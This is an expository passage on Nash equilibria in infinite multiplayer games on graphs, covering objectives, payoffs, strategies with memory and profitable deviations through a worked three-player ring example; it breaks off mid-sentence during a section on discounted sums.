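# Nash equilibria in infinite games on graphs: profitable deviations and the coalition of the other players

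## How is an infinite game on a graph played?

An infinite game on a graph models several agents who take turns forever in a system with finitely many states. The states are the vertices of a directed graph, and each vertex belongs to one of the players. A token sits on one vertex at a time, and the player who owns that vertex moves the token along an outgoing edge to the next vertex. The moves form an infinite path, which each player judges by their own standard.

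The model belongs to game theory, but computer scientists have done much of the work on it. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, connects it to automata theory, logic, and the verification and synthesis of programs. Synthesis means constructing a controller automatically from a description of what it must achieve. *Computer aided synthesis* (Bruyère, 2017) gives the example of a plane's autopilot, which controls the speed but not the weather, so one can treat the autopilot and the weather as two players with opposite aims. This two-player model does not suit a system with several components whose aims partly agree, such as users who share a network. Each component is then a player, and one looks for a Nash equilibrium rather than a strategy that succeeds against everybody. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which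 no player gains by changing strategy alone.

### The arena and the example game

The *arena* is a directed graph together with a division of its vertices among the players. In symbols, it has a finite set V of vertices, a set E of edges (ordered pairs of vertices), and a partition of V into V₁, V₂ and so on, where Vᵢ holds the vertices of player i. At least one edge leaves every vertex, so the token never gets stuck. A *play* is an infinite path ρ = ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂… through the arena. A *history* is a finite path, the record of what has happened so far. Only one player moves at a time, and everybody sees every move. (In some other models the players move simultaneously, which makes much of the theory harder.)

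Here is a game with three players and six vertices, small enough to follow by hand:

- At a, player 1 moves to s or to b.
- At b, player 2 moves to t or to c.
- At c, player 3 moves to u or back to a.
- At s, t and u the only edge is a loop, so a token that gets there stays forever.

Play starts at a. Nobody has a choice at s, t or u, so their ownership makes no difference; let s belong to player 1, t to player 2 and u to player 3. There are four kinds of play:

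| Kind of play | Shortest instance | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in s | a s s s … | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ends in t | a b t t t … | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in u | a b c u u u … | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circles forever | a b c a b c … | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are kinds of play rather than single plays, because the token can go round the ring any number of times before a player moves it out. For example, the play a b c a b c a s s s … also ends in s and gives payoffs of 1, 2 and 2. All three players like endless circling best, but they disagree about the exits. Player 1 prefers t to s, and player 2 prefers s to t. Both do worst at u, while player 3 does worst at t.

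In *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025) study games of this shape, in which each end point is a separate result and all plays that never reach an end point count as one further result. They credit Washburn (1990) with the two-player version, in which the players have opposed interests and endless play is a draw. They call a game "play-once" if each player decides at only one vertex. One of their examples is a ring of three players with three exits, though the players' preferences differ from those above.

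### Why the play never ends

Although no real system runs forever, Brice (2025) defends the infinite horizon in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* with the example of a hydroelectric dam, while granting that it can look like a bold abstraction. The dam's controller decides when to release water and when to supply electricity, and the rest depends on the weather and the grid operator. Suppose the controller has to meet every request for power. The number of requests over the dam's working life is hard to bound in advance, so any last round in the model would be arbitrary, and a controller that works up to round 10,000 may fail in the next one. With infinite play, the requirement to meet every request, however many there are, becomes a simple condition on one infinite path.

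Games that end fit into the same model if each end point has an edge to itself, so that the token loops there forever. The flood vertex in Brice's dam has such a loop, as do s, t and u in the example game, and Gurvich's *Backward induction in presence of cycles* (2017) treats end points in the same way. On an arena with no cycles apart from these loops, one can settle the final decisions first and work back to the start. When play can go round a cycle forever, as on the ring a, b, c, there is no final decision from which to reason backwards.

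Because the graph is finite, every infinite path visits at least one vertex infinitely often, and most of the questions below depend on which vertices those are. Many of the paths that matter are also *lassos*, each consisting of a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever. A lasso can be described with finitely many symbols, which makes it easier to compute with. Every play of the example game is a lasso.

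### Strategies and outcomes

A *strategy* for player i is a function that maps each history ending at one of player i's vertices to a next vertex that the current vertex has an edge to. In the example game, player 1 chooses between s and b after the histories a, a b c a, a b c a b c a, and so on. So a strategy for player 1 amounts to an infinite list of these choices, one for each visit to a.

The list may include entries that are never used. If player 1 moves to s on the first visit to a, the token never returns to a, yet the strategy still specifies a move for the second visit. Strategies are defined this way because the theory of equilibrium depends on the moves chosen for unexpected histories, which determine what the other players would do if somebody left the expected path.

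A *strategy profile* is one strategy for each player. Once the starting vertex is known, a profile of non-random strategies leaves exactly one play possible, because after every history exactly one player is to move and that player's strategy picks exactly one edge. This play is the *outcome* of the profile. Take the following profile in the example game:

- Player 1 always moves to b.
- Player 2 moves to c on the first visit to b, and to t on any later visit.
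- Player 3 always moves back to a.

From a, player 1 moves the token to b. This is the first visit to b, so player 2 moves it to c, and player 3 returns it to a. Player 1 moves to b again. The history is now a b c a b. Since b has been visited before, player 2 moves the token to t, where it stays. The outcome is a b c a b t t t …, and the players receive 2, 1 and 0.

In *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) also let a strategy choose the next edge at random. A profile then gives a probability distribution over plays, and players compare their probabilities of winning instead of comparing two plays. From here on, strategies are non-random unless stated otherwise.

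### Objectives: plays that a player wins or loses

In many applications, a player either wins or loses a play. The player's *objective* is the set of plays that the player wins, and the payoff is 1 for a play in this set and 0 for any other. Six types of objective are common in the literature. The instances in the table use the arena of the example game but not its payoffs.

| Objective | The player wins if … | Instance |
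|---|---|---|
| Reachability | the token visits a chosen set U at least once | U = {u}: the player wins the plays that end in u |
| Safety | the token never visits U | U = {t}: the player wins every play that does not end in t |
| Büchi | the token visits U infinitely often | U = {a}: the player wins only if the token circles forever |
| Co-Büchi | the token visits U only finitely often | U = {a}: the player wins if the token ever leaves the ring |
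| Parity | every vertex carries a whole number, its colour, and the largest colour that recurs forever is even | a and b have colour 1, c has 2, t and u have 3, s has 4: the player wins if the token circles forever or ends in s |
| Muller | the set of vertices that recur forever is one of a chosen family of sets | the family contains {a, b, c} and {t}: the player wins if the token circles forever or ends in t |

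Parity can express a practical ranking of duties, though it looks the most artificial of the six. Brice describes a robot that takes parcels from a warehouse to an apartment block and to a castle, whose owner pays for a premium service. If castle parcels keep arriving forever, the robot must keep delivering them. The apartment block counts only if castle parcels eventually stop, and then the same rule applies to it. Five colours encode this: 4 for a delivery to the castle, 3 for the arrival of a castle parcel, 2 for a delivery to the block, 1 for the arrival of a block parcel and 0 for everything else. If castle parcels keep coming and the robot neglects them, the largest recurring colour is 3 and the robot loses, whatever it does for the block. Once castle parcels have stopped, colours 3 and 4 no longer recur, and the outcome depends on colours 2 and 1 in the same way.

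Brice uses the smallest recurring colour, whereas the table uses the largest. The two versions are equivalent because replacing each colour p by 2d − p, where d is the highest colour in use, reverses the order and keeps even numbers even.

Some of these types are special cases of others. A Büchi objective is a parity objective with colour 2 on U and colour 1 elsewhere, and a co-Büchi objective is one with colour 1 on U and colour 0 elsewhere. Every parity objective is a Muller objective, because the set of recurring vertices determines the largest colour that recurs. Once a player faces an adversary, the opposite of the player's objective also matters, because that is the adversary's objective. The opposite of a reachability objective is a safety objective, the opposite of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective, and the opposite of a parity objective is another parity objective, with every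 colour raised by one.

### Payoffs that are numbers

Winning and losing cannot express how much energy a system uses or how long a user waits, so we give each edge from v to v′ a numerical weight w(v, v′), usually a separate one for each player. We then combine the infinitely many weights along a play into one payoff. This report uses three ways of combining them.

The *mean-payoff* is the long-run average weight per move:

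MP(ρ) = lim inf, as n → ∞, of (1/n) · (w(ρ₀, ρ₁) + w(ρ₁, ρ₂) + … + w(ρₙ₋₁, ρₙ))

The *discounted sum* multiplies each weight by a further factor λ, where 0 < λ < 1, so that later moves count for less:

Disc(ρ) = w(ρ₀, ρ₁) + λ · w(ρ₁, ρ₂) + λ² · w(ρ₂, ρ₃) + …

The *cost of reaching a target* adds up the weights until the token first arrives there:

Cost(ρ) = w(ρ₀, ρ₁) + … + w(ρₙ₋₁, ρₙ), where n is the first index at which ρₙ lies in the target, and Cost(ρ) = +∞ if there is no such index

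A player tries to maximise a payoff or minimise a cost. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.

The mean-payoff uses a "lim inf" because the running average may not converge. If the weights are one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The lim inf is, roughly, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, here 1/3. On a lasso, the running average converges, and the mean-payoff is the average weight of the repeated cycle.

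The definitions allow players in the same game to use different measures, as in a small example from *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe, 2012). The token starts at A. Player 1 moves it from A to B or D, player 2 moves it from B to A or C, and from C and D it can only return to B. The moves from A to B, from B to A and from B to C cost 1 each, the move from A to D costs 2, and the moves out of C and D cost 3 each. Player 1 wants to reach C at the lowest total cost, and player 2 wants a low average cost per move. If the token alternates between A and B forever, it never reaches C, so player 1's cost is infinite, while player 2's average is 1. On the play A B C B C …, player 1's cost is 1 + 1 = 2, and player 2's average is also 2, because the repeated cycle has one move of cost 1 and one of cost 3.

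Delay can greatly reduce the discounted sum without changing the mean-payoff. If a plant produces one unit of hydrogen at every step, its mean-payoff is 1, and its discounted sum with λ = 1/2 is 2. If the plant instead stands idle for the first ten steps, the discounted sum falls to 1/512, but the mean-payoff is still 1, as it would be after ten million idle steps. Brice, who uses a solar hydrogen plant to motivate both measures, notes that caring only about the asymptotic average may seem bold, since uncertainty grows with time and one may reasonably prefer output now. Mean-payoff suits a system that will run long enough for its start-up phase to be negligible.

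The example game is a mean-payoff game if its edges are given suitable weights, one number per player. Each of the three edges of the ring gets (3, 3, 3), and the loops at s, t and u get (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), respectively. The three edges that lead out of the ring can have any weights, because a play uses at most one of them, and only once.

### Whether the past counts

A payoff is *prefix-independent* if changing a finite beginning of the play does not affect the payoff. That is, f(hρ) = f(ρ) for every history h and play ρ such that hρ, which follows h and then ρ, is a path through the arena. The example game has this property because its payoffs depend only on where the token ends up. All Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives also have it, as does the mean-payoff.

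Reachability and safety are not prefix-independent, because a single early visit to U settles the outcome. The cost of reaching a target is not prefix-independent either, since every costly detour on the way increases it. The discounted sum depends on the past in a milder way. A history h with m moves adds a fixed amount and multiplies the value of the continuation by λᵐ, so it changes the total but not the ranking of two continuations. Bruyère calls such payoffs prefix-linear. Reachability is not even prefix-linear, because once the history has visited the target, a continuation that visits it again is no better than one that does not.

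With a prefix-independent payoff, what player 2 can still achieve from b does not depend on how the token got there or how often it has visited b before, so one number per vertex is enough to record it. With a reachability objective, one would also have to remember at least whether the token has already visited the target.

### How much a strategy remembers

A general strategy may use the whole history, which grows without limit, and no physical controller can store that. Hence the interest in simpler strategies. A *positional* strategy is a non-random strategy that depends only on the current vertex, so the player makes the same move at every visit. In the profile computed above, players 1 and 3 have positional strategies. Player 2 does not, because the move at b depends on whether the token has been there before. (The word "memoryless", common in this literature, is sometimes a synonym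 for positional, but Alluwaym and colleagues also apply it to strategies that pick an edge at random with fixed probabilities at each vertex.)

A *finite-memory* strategy is one that a machine with finitely many states can carry out. Brihaye and colleagues describe the machine by a set M of memory states, an initial state, an update rule that maps the current state and the vertex under the token to the next state, and a choice rule that maps the current state and one of the player's own vertices to a move. Player 2 needs only two states, "b has not come up yet" and "b has come up". The machine starts in the first state, in which the choice at b is c. After the first visit to b, it switches to the second state, in which the choice is t. A positional strategy is a finite-memory strategy whose machine has only one state.

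Some objectives require memory even in a one-player game. In an example from Bruyère, the player moves a token from a middle vertex v₀ to either v₁ or v₂, and the token must then return to v₀. Suppose the player has the Muller objective of visiting all three vertices infinitely often. A positional strategy fails because it always chooses the same side. Alternating between the sides succeeds and requires two memory states. Memory is also necessary in this arena for some mean-payoff objectives. If the edges on one side have weight 0, those on the other have weight 2, and the player must achieve an average of exactly 1, a positional strategy yields 0 or 2, while alternating yields 1. No finite-memory strategy can follow the doubling pattern from earlier, with one trip to the left, two to the right, four to the left and so on, because the blocks grow forever.

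When every player uses finite memory, the outcome is always a lasso. The current vertex and the players' memory states together determine the rest of the play, and there are only finitely many combinations of them. The profile above has twelve, from six vertices and player 2's two memory states, so some combination must recur within twelve moves, and the play repeats from that combination's first occurrence onwards.

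In the example game, each player has two positional strategies, which makes eight positional profiles. Four of them end in s, two in t, one in u, and one circles forever. Boros and colleagues allow only positional strategies, so they can analyze a game of this size by comparing eight cases. Allowing memory adds no new payoffs here, since the eight profiles already produce all four kinds of play. It adds new plays, such as a b c a b t t t …, in which a player cooperates for a while and then stops, and it lets players base their moves on what the others have done.

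## When is a strategy profile a Nash equilibrium?

The condition for a Nash equilibrium, that no player gains by changing strategy alone, can be written as an inequality. Let σ be a strategy profile and ⟨σ⟩ its outcome from the starting vertex. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everybody except player i, and (σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) for the profile that results when player i switches to τᵢ. If fᵢ is player i's payoff, then σ is a Nash equilibrium when

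fᵢ(⟨σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ⟩) ≤ fᵢ(⟨σ⟩) for every player i and every strategy τᵢ of player i.

Any such τᵢ is a *deviation*, and it is a *profitable deviation* if it violates the inequality. If any player has a profitable deviation, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

Player i may switch to any strategy τᵢ, including one with unlimited memory, even if σ is positional, and may choose τᵢ in full knowledge of σ₋ᵢ. The players switch one at a time, so the definition does not cover two players who switch together. Because the inequality is weak, switching from an equilibrium strategy may leave a player's payoff unchanged. The inequality involves only that player's own payoff, and Bruyère remarks in *Synthesis of Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* that each player is indifferent to what the others receive.

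### Costs, wins and losses

If the players minimise costs, the inequality is reversed, so σ is a Nash equilibrium when costᵢ(⟨σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ⟩) ≥ costᵢ(⟨σ⟩) for every player i and every strategy τᵢ of that player. *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (2012) covers games of this kind, where every edge has a non-negative cost for each player.

In the game of Brihaye and colleagues, player 1 wants to reach C at low cost and player 2 wants a low average cost. Suppose player 1 always moves from A to B and player 2 always moves from B back to A, so the token never reaches C. Player 1's cost is infinite, but the only alternative at A is the detour through D, which leads back to B and leaves the cost infinite. Player 2 cannot improve on an average of 1, since no edge costs less. Neither player can do better alone, so the profile is an equilibrium. If player 2 always moves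 from B to C instead, both players have a cost of 2, and player 2 can lower the average to 1 by always going back to A. That profile is therefore not an equilibrium, although player 1 would much prefer it.

In a win-or-lose game, where Ωᵢ is player i's objective, the condition is that if ⟨σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ⟩ is in Ωᵢ, then ⟨σ⟩ is also in Ωᵢ. A winning player cannot gain by deviating, so only the losing players need checking, and a profile in which everyone wins is always a Nash equilibrium. Proofs in the field routinely use this shortcut. For example, *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2023) considers deviations only by players whose objectives the outcome does not satisfy.

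Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, adds that if all the strategies in σ are non-random, allowing random deviations does not change whether σ is a Nash equilibrium. If a losing player could win with positive probability by randomising, then at least one winning play is compatible with the others' strategies, and the player can follow that play without randomising.

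### Four profiles of the example game

A positional profile of the three-player ring is a list of the choices at a, b and c. For instance, in (b, t, u), player 1 moves from a to b, player 2 from b to t and player 3 from c to u. Play starts at a.

- **(b, t, u)** produces a b t t t … and the payoffs 2, 1 and 0. If player 1 moves to s, the payoff falls from 2 to 1. If player 2 moves to c, player 3 sends the token to u, and player 2 gets 0 instead of 1. Player 3 does worst of all at t but can do nothing about it, because the token never reaches c. This is an equilibrium.
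- **(s, c, u)** produces a s s s … and the payoffs 1, 2 and 2. If player 1 moves to b, the token continues to c and then to u, where player 1 gets 0. Players 2 and 3 never move, so no change in their strategies affects the play. This is an equilibrium too.
- **(b, c, a)** circles forever and gives everybody 3. No play of the game gives anybody more, so it is an equilibrium.
- **(s, t, u)** produces a s s s …, with payoffs 1, 2 and 2. If player 1 moves to b, player 2 sends the token to t, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. This deviation is profitable, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

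These checks cover deviations with memory as well as positional ones. In the third profile, for instance, player 1 could circle ten times before leaving for s, but the payoff would still be 1.

The other four positional profiles are not equilibria. Player 1 gains by moving to b in both (s, t, a) and (s, c, a), and player 2 gains by moving to c in (b, t, a). In (b, c, u), which ends in u, all three players have profitable deviations. The earlier profile with memory, in which player 2 moves to c on the first visit to b and to t later, is not an equilibrium either. Player 2 could get 3 instead of 1 by always moving to c, and player 3 could get 1 instead of 0 by taking the exit to u.

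### The others keep their strategies, not their moves

The profiles (s, c, u) and (s, t, u) produce the same play, a s s s …, and therefore the same payoffs, but only (s, c, u) is an equilibrium. They differ in player 2's choice at b, a vertex that the token never reaches. So the play alone is not enough to tell whether a profile is an equilibrium, because that also depends on what the other players would have done at vertices the token never reaches.

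This is because σ₋ᵢ consists of whole strategies, including the moves they prescribe after unexpected histories. When player i deviates, the other players keep following the same strategies, but their moves may change because the history is different.

A profile with memory shows how far apart the two things can be:

- Player 1 moves to b on the first visit to a, and to s on any later visit.
- Player 2 always moves to c.
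- Player 3 moves back to a on the first visit to c, and to u on any later visit.

The outcome is a b c a s s s …, with payoffs 1, 2 and 2. The other players' strategies stay fixed when player 1 deviates, and player 3's strategy sends the token to u on the second visit to c. Player 1 would therefore get 0 by staying on the ring, so leaving for s is the best reply. Staying would give player 1 a payoff of 3 only if players 2 and 3 kept repeating the moves they make in this play, which keep the token on the ring. Player 2 could exit to t and player 3 could exit to u, but each would get 1 instead of 2, so the profile is an equilibrium.

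Player 3 never makes the planned move to u, but the equilibrium depends on it as a threat. Ummels (2008) uses the term "threat strategies", also known as trigger strategies, and traces them to the theory of repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly. The definition requires only that player 1 cannot gain by deviating if player 3 carries out the threat, not that player 3 would want to carry it out.

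### Several equilibria, some of them bad for everyone

The three positional equilibria of the example game have payoffs (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and all three players prefer the last one. An equilibrium need not be a good compromise, since the definition requires only that no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone.

To get from (s, c, u) to (b, c, a), players 1 and 3 must both change their strategies. If player 1 changes alone, the token goes to u. If player 3 changes alone, the play stays the same, because player 1 still leaves for s at once. Similarly, players 2 and 3 must both change their strategies to get from (b, t, u) to (b, c, a).

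In an even simpler example from Brice, two people may sign a document, one after the other. If both sign, both earn money; otherwise neither does. The profile in which both sign is an equilibrium, and so is the profile in which each player's strategy is never to sign, because a single signature earns nothing. Bruyère finds the same pattern in a small exchange protocol, where two players with reachability objectives both lose in one equilibrium and both win in another.

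When a game has several equilibria, the players may also fail to coordinate on one, even if none of them is bad. *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2010) gives a standard example. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they go together to the concert that person prefers, 1 if they go together to the other one, and 0 if they go separately. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. But if each person plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they end up at different concerts, which is not an equilibrium.

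The ring has the same difficulty. Suppose players 1 and 2 play their strategies from (b, c, a), while player 3 plays its strategy from (s, c, u). Each strategy belongs to some equilibrium, but together they form (b, c, u), and the token ends in u, where players 1 and 2 get nothing. The definition covers which profiles are stable, but not how the players would agree on one.

### The starting vertex

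Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on where play begins. So far the token has started at a. The table also gives the results for the other two vertices of the ring. At s, t and u no player has a choice, so every profile is an equilibrium from those vertices.

| Profile | From a | From b | From c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, t, u) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (s, c, u) | Yes | No: player 2 gets 1 instead of 0 by moving to t | No: player 3 gets 2 instead of 1 by moving to a |
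| (b, c, a) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (s, t, u) | No: player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 by moving to b | Yes | No: player 3 gets 2 instead of 1 by moving to a |

The second row shows why. When play starts at a, the choices of c at b and u at c are only threats, which deter player 1 without lowering anyone's payoff. When play starts at b, players 2 and 3 have to make these moves, and both would rather make different ones.

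Alluwaym and colleagues therefore define an *everywhere Nash equilibrium* as a profile that is a Nash equilibrium from every vertex of the arena. In the table, (b, t, u) and (b, c, a) meet this condition, but (s, c, u) does not. Every player still does worse under (b, t, u) than under (b, c, a), so the stronger condition does not rule out bad equilibria.

The property suits the method of building a profile vertex by vertex. Suppose a player's move from a new vertex leads to one that is already settled. Any profitable deviation from the new vertex by a player who does not own it must contain a profitable deviation from the settled vertex. If the settled part is stable from each of its vertices, no such deviation exists, and only the owner's choice at the new vertex remains to be checked.

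An everywhere equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every starting vertex. It resembles a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which remains a Nash equilibrium after every history from a given start, including histories the profile would never produce. Alluwaym and colleagues give a two-player reachability game with a profile that is subgame-perfect from one vertex but is not an everywhere equilibrium. Two vertices are enough for such an example. Let player 2 own x, which has a loop and an edge to y, and let the only edge from y lead back to x. Player 2 wants to visit y, but their strategy is to loop at x forever. If play starts at y, player 2 has already won whatever happens later, so the profile is subgame-perfect from y. If play starts at x, player 2 loses but could win by moving to y, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium from x.

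The converse can also fail when strategies have memory. In the ring, let the players follow (s, c, u) after every history that began at a, and (b, c, a) after every other history. This profile is an equilibrium from every vertex, because the strategies used from each starting vertex are stable from that vertex. But it is not subgame-perfect from a, because after the history a b, player 2 still plans to move to c, after which play goes to u, and would do better at t.

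No player can profit by deviating, whatever the history, from the memoryless profiles that Alluwaym and colleagues construct for games with reachability, safety and certain simple Muller objectives. A memoryless strategy ignores the past, so a deviation that is profitable after some history would also be profitable in a new game that starts where the history ends.

### From matrix games to games on graphs

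The idea of a Nash equilibrium is much older than the study of games on graphs. According to Brice, the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to introduce it, under another name, in 1838. Cournot was studying competition between two firms. John Nash, who also had economics in mind, gave the general definition around 1950 for *matrix games*, in which the players each pick a strategy from a list at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. Nash's existence theorem for these games relies on random choices. In matching pennies, for example, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so for every non-random pair of choices, one player would do better by changing.

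A matrix game lasts one round. Ummels's 2010 book traces how the theory was extended to longer games. In 1950 Harold Kuhn showed that finite games in which players take turns, knowing all earlier moves, have equilibria in which no player randomizes. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced games that can go on forever over a finite set of states, with chance influencing the transitions. Such a game could in principle still be written as a matrix with one row or column per strategy, but the matrix would be infinite, and Nash's theorem does not cover that case.

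Computer scientists came to infinite games separately. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber used a two-player game to solve Church's problem, which asks for a circuit that turns an endless input into a correct endless output, letter by letter. The circuit has to work for every input, so the second player is treated as an opponent. Nash equilibria add little in that setting because, as Ummels notes in the 2008 paper, asking whether a two-player game with opposite objectives has an equilibrium with a given result is the same as asking who can force a win.

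Researchers combined the two lines of work by putting more players on the graph and giving each their own objective. In *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2004), Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski studied n players on a finite graph whose goals need not conflict. They mostly consider games with simultaneous moves and chance, but they also treat games in which at most one player has a real choice at each state. These include turn-based games without chance as a special case. For objectives such as parity, they prove that an equilibrium exists and show how to compute one. In *Rational Behaviour and Strategy Construction in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (2006), Ummels argued that subgame-perfect equilibrium is the better notion for such games.

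In the 2008 paper, Ummels returns to Nash equilibria and points out that the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues may compute an equilibrium in which every player loses, even when the same game has another in which every player wins. Such a result would hardly satisfy a system designer. Ummels therefore poses the more demanding problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies between a given lower and upper bound.

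## What makes a deviation profitable?

A deviation is a whole strategy, so it can differ from the original in infinitely many choices, many of which may have no effect. In the profile (s, c, a) of the example game, player 1 always leaves the ring for s, player 2 always moves to c, and player 3 always moves back to a. The play is a s s s …, and player 1 gets 1. Suppose player 1 plans to move to b after the history a b c a and changes nothing else. The token still goes to s on the first move, so this history never occurs and player 1's payoff stays at 1.

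If player 1 also moves to b at the start, the token goes round the ring once, so the history a b c a occurs and the other change takes effect too. A change therefore matters only if its history lies on the new play. *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to count the steps of a deviation. Suppose player i switches from σᵢ to τᵢ. A *departure* (the paper's term is "deviation step") is a history h that ends at one of player i's vertices, lies on the new play ⟨σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ⟩, and satisfies τᵢ(h) ≠ σᵢ(h). A deviation without departures does not change the play, so it cannot be profitable.

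We can therefore find player i's best deviation by looking only at the plays that player i can produce while the others keep their strategies. If the others' strategies are positional, we delete every edge that they could choose but don't. In (s, c, a), this removes the edges from b to t and from c to u. Player 1 can then go round the ring any finite number of times and leave for s, for a payoff of 1, or go round forever, for a payoff of 3. If the others use finite memory, the same method works on a larger graph whose vertices also record their memory states.

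### The first point of departure

Suppose the old play ρ and the new play ρ′ differ. Both begin at the same vertex, so there is an index n such that ρ₀…ρₙ = ρ′₀…ρ′ₙ but ρₙ₊₁ ≠ ρ′ₙ₊₁. The shared history ρ₀…ρₙ is the *first point of departure*.

The last vertex the original and deviating plays share before they diverge, ρₙ, always belongs to the deviating player. If it belonged to another player j, then j would follow the same strategy σⱼ after the same history in both plays, and would choose the same next vertex. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, use this fact to build equilibria, because it lets the other players work out whom to respond to. It depends on only one player moving at a time. When players move simultaneously, they may be unable to tell from an unexpected vertex who deviated.

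A player can first depart from the play a b t t t … at two points. Player 1 can move to s after the history a, and player 2 can move to c after the history a b. Player 3 cannot depart from this play, because the token never reaches c. The play that circles forever has infinitely many such points, because each player can leave in any round.

The payoff determines whether the timing of the first departure matters. With a prefix-independent payoff, it makes no difference. With a discounted sum, delaying the departure by n moves multiplies the gain by λⁿ, where λ is the discount factor. If λ = 1/2, a departure that would gain 4 at the start gains only 4/1024 after ten moves. It is still profitable, because the definition sets no minimum gain. With a reachability objective, no departure is profitable once the token has visited the target, since the player has already won.

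### One departure may not be enough

In (s, c, a), player 1 gains nothing by departing to b once, because when the token comes back to a, player 1 follows the old strategy, leaves for s and gets 1. Any finite number of departures gives the same payoff, and player 1 gets 3 only by departing on every visit to a.

Replacing s with b makes player 1 deviate infinitely often, because a positional choice applies to every visit to the vertex. This is easy to overlook because only one entry changes in the list of positional choices.

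Sometimes a player can profit by departing from a strategy finitely many times but not by departing only once. Let player 1 always move to s and player 3 always move back to a, while player 2 moves to c on the first visit to b and to t on any later visit. If player 1 departs once, the play is a b c a s s s … and player 1's payoff is still 1. If player 1 departs twice, the play is a b c a b t t t … and the payoff is 2. If player 2 waited until the hundredth visit before moving to t, player 1 would need a hundred departures to profit.

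In the 2015 paper, Brihaye and colleagues define two weaker kinds of equilibrium. In a *weak Nash equilibrium*, no player gains by a deviation with finitely many departures. In a *very weak Nash equilibrium*, no player gains by a deviation whose only departure is at the starting vertex. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a weak Nash equilibrium, and every weak Nash equilibrium is a very weak one. The profile with the two-state player 2 is very weak but not weak, and (s, c, a) is weak but not a Nash equilibrium.

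The eight positional profiles of the example game, with play starting at a, divide as follows:

| Profiles | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (b, c, a), (b, t, u), (s, c, u) | Nash equilibrium | No deviation pays |
| (s, c, a) | Weak only | Player 1 gains by never leaving the ring, but not by delaying the exit |
| (b, t, a) | Weak only | Player 2 gains by never leaving the ring, but not by delaying the exit |
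| (s, t, a), (s, t, u) | Not even weak | Player 1 gains by one move to b, after which player 2 sends the token to t |
| (b, c, u) | Not even weak | Player 1 gains by one move to s, and player 2 by one move to t |

Brihaye and colleagues' own example has the same structure but only two players, on a ring of two vertices with one exit from each. Player 2 leaves the ring at a cost of 1. The cost is still 1 if Player 2 returns to the other vertex any finite number of times before leaving, but it is 0 if Player 2 keeps returning forever.

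### When is it enough to check single departures?

Game theorists often test a profile with the *one-shot deviation principle*, which goes back to Kuhn's work on finite games. For each history, including those the profile never produces, they check whether the player to move would gain by changing only that choice and then returning to the original strategy. Because the test covers unreached histories, a profile that passes is a candidate for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, not just a Nash equilibrium.

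Passing the test rules out every profitable deviation with finitely many departures. If there were any, one of them would have the fewest departures. From its last departure onwards, this deviation changes only a single choice, which by assumption does not raise the player's payoff. Undoing that change therefore does not lower the payoff, and it leaves a profitable deviation with one departure fewer, which is a contradiction. In the example where player 1 needs two departures, player 1's strategy fails the test at the history a b c a, where a single move to b raises the payoff from 1 to 2.

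But (s, c, a) passes the test after every history:

- At a, player 1 gets 1 by moving to s, and also 1 by moving to b once.
- At b, player 2 gets 2 by moving to c, because the token goes on to s, and only 1 by moving to t.
- At c, player 3 gets 2 by moving to a and only 1 by moving to u.

The profile is nevertheless not a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 can get 3 by circling forever. So the principle fails in this game.

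It fails because player 1's payoff jumps at the limit. Let ρₖ be the play that goes round the ring k times and then ends in s. As k grows, ρₖ agrees with endless circling for longer, so these plays converge to it. Every ρₖ gives player 1 a payoff of 1, but endless circling gives 3. A payoff f is *continuous* if f(ρₖ) converges to f(ρ) whenever the plays ρₖ converge to ρ.

With continuous payoffs, a weak Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Any deviation with infinitely many departures can be cut off after the first k, so that the player then returns to the old strategy. The shortened deviation has only finitely many departures, so it is not profitable. As k grows, the resulting plays converge to the play of the full deviation, and by continuity the full deviation is not profitable either. The argument needs only lower semicontinuity, which means that the payoff never jumps up in the limit,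 because a downward jump would make the full deviation less profitable.

Reachability objectives have this property. If the limit play visits the target, it does so after finitely many moves, so plays that agree with it for long enough visit the target too. The same reasoning covers the cost of reaching a target. Safety objectives lack the property. If player 2's objective in the profile (b, t, a) is to avoid t, player 2 loses however long it delays the move to t, but wins if it never makes that move. With Büchi objectives and mean-payoff, the payoff can also jump up in the limit, as it does in the ring.

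### Discounted gains show early

The discounted sum is continuous, and one can even calculate how soon a gain becomes certain. Let W be the largest absolute value of a weight, and let Dₙ(ρ) be the discounted sum of the first n moves of ρ. The remaining moves can change the total by at most λⁿW + λⁿ⁺¹W + …, so

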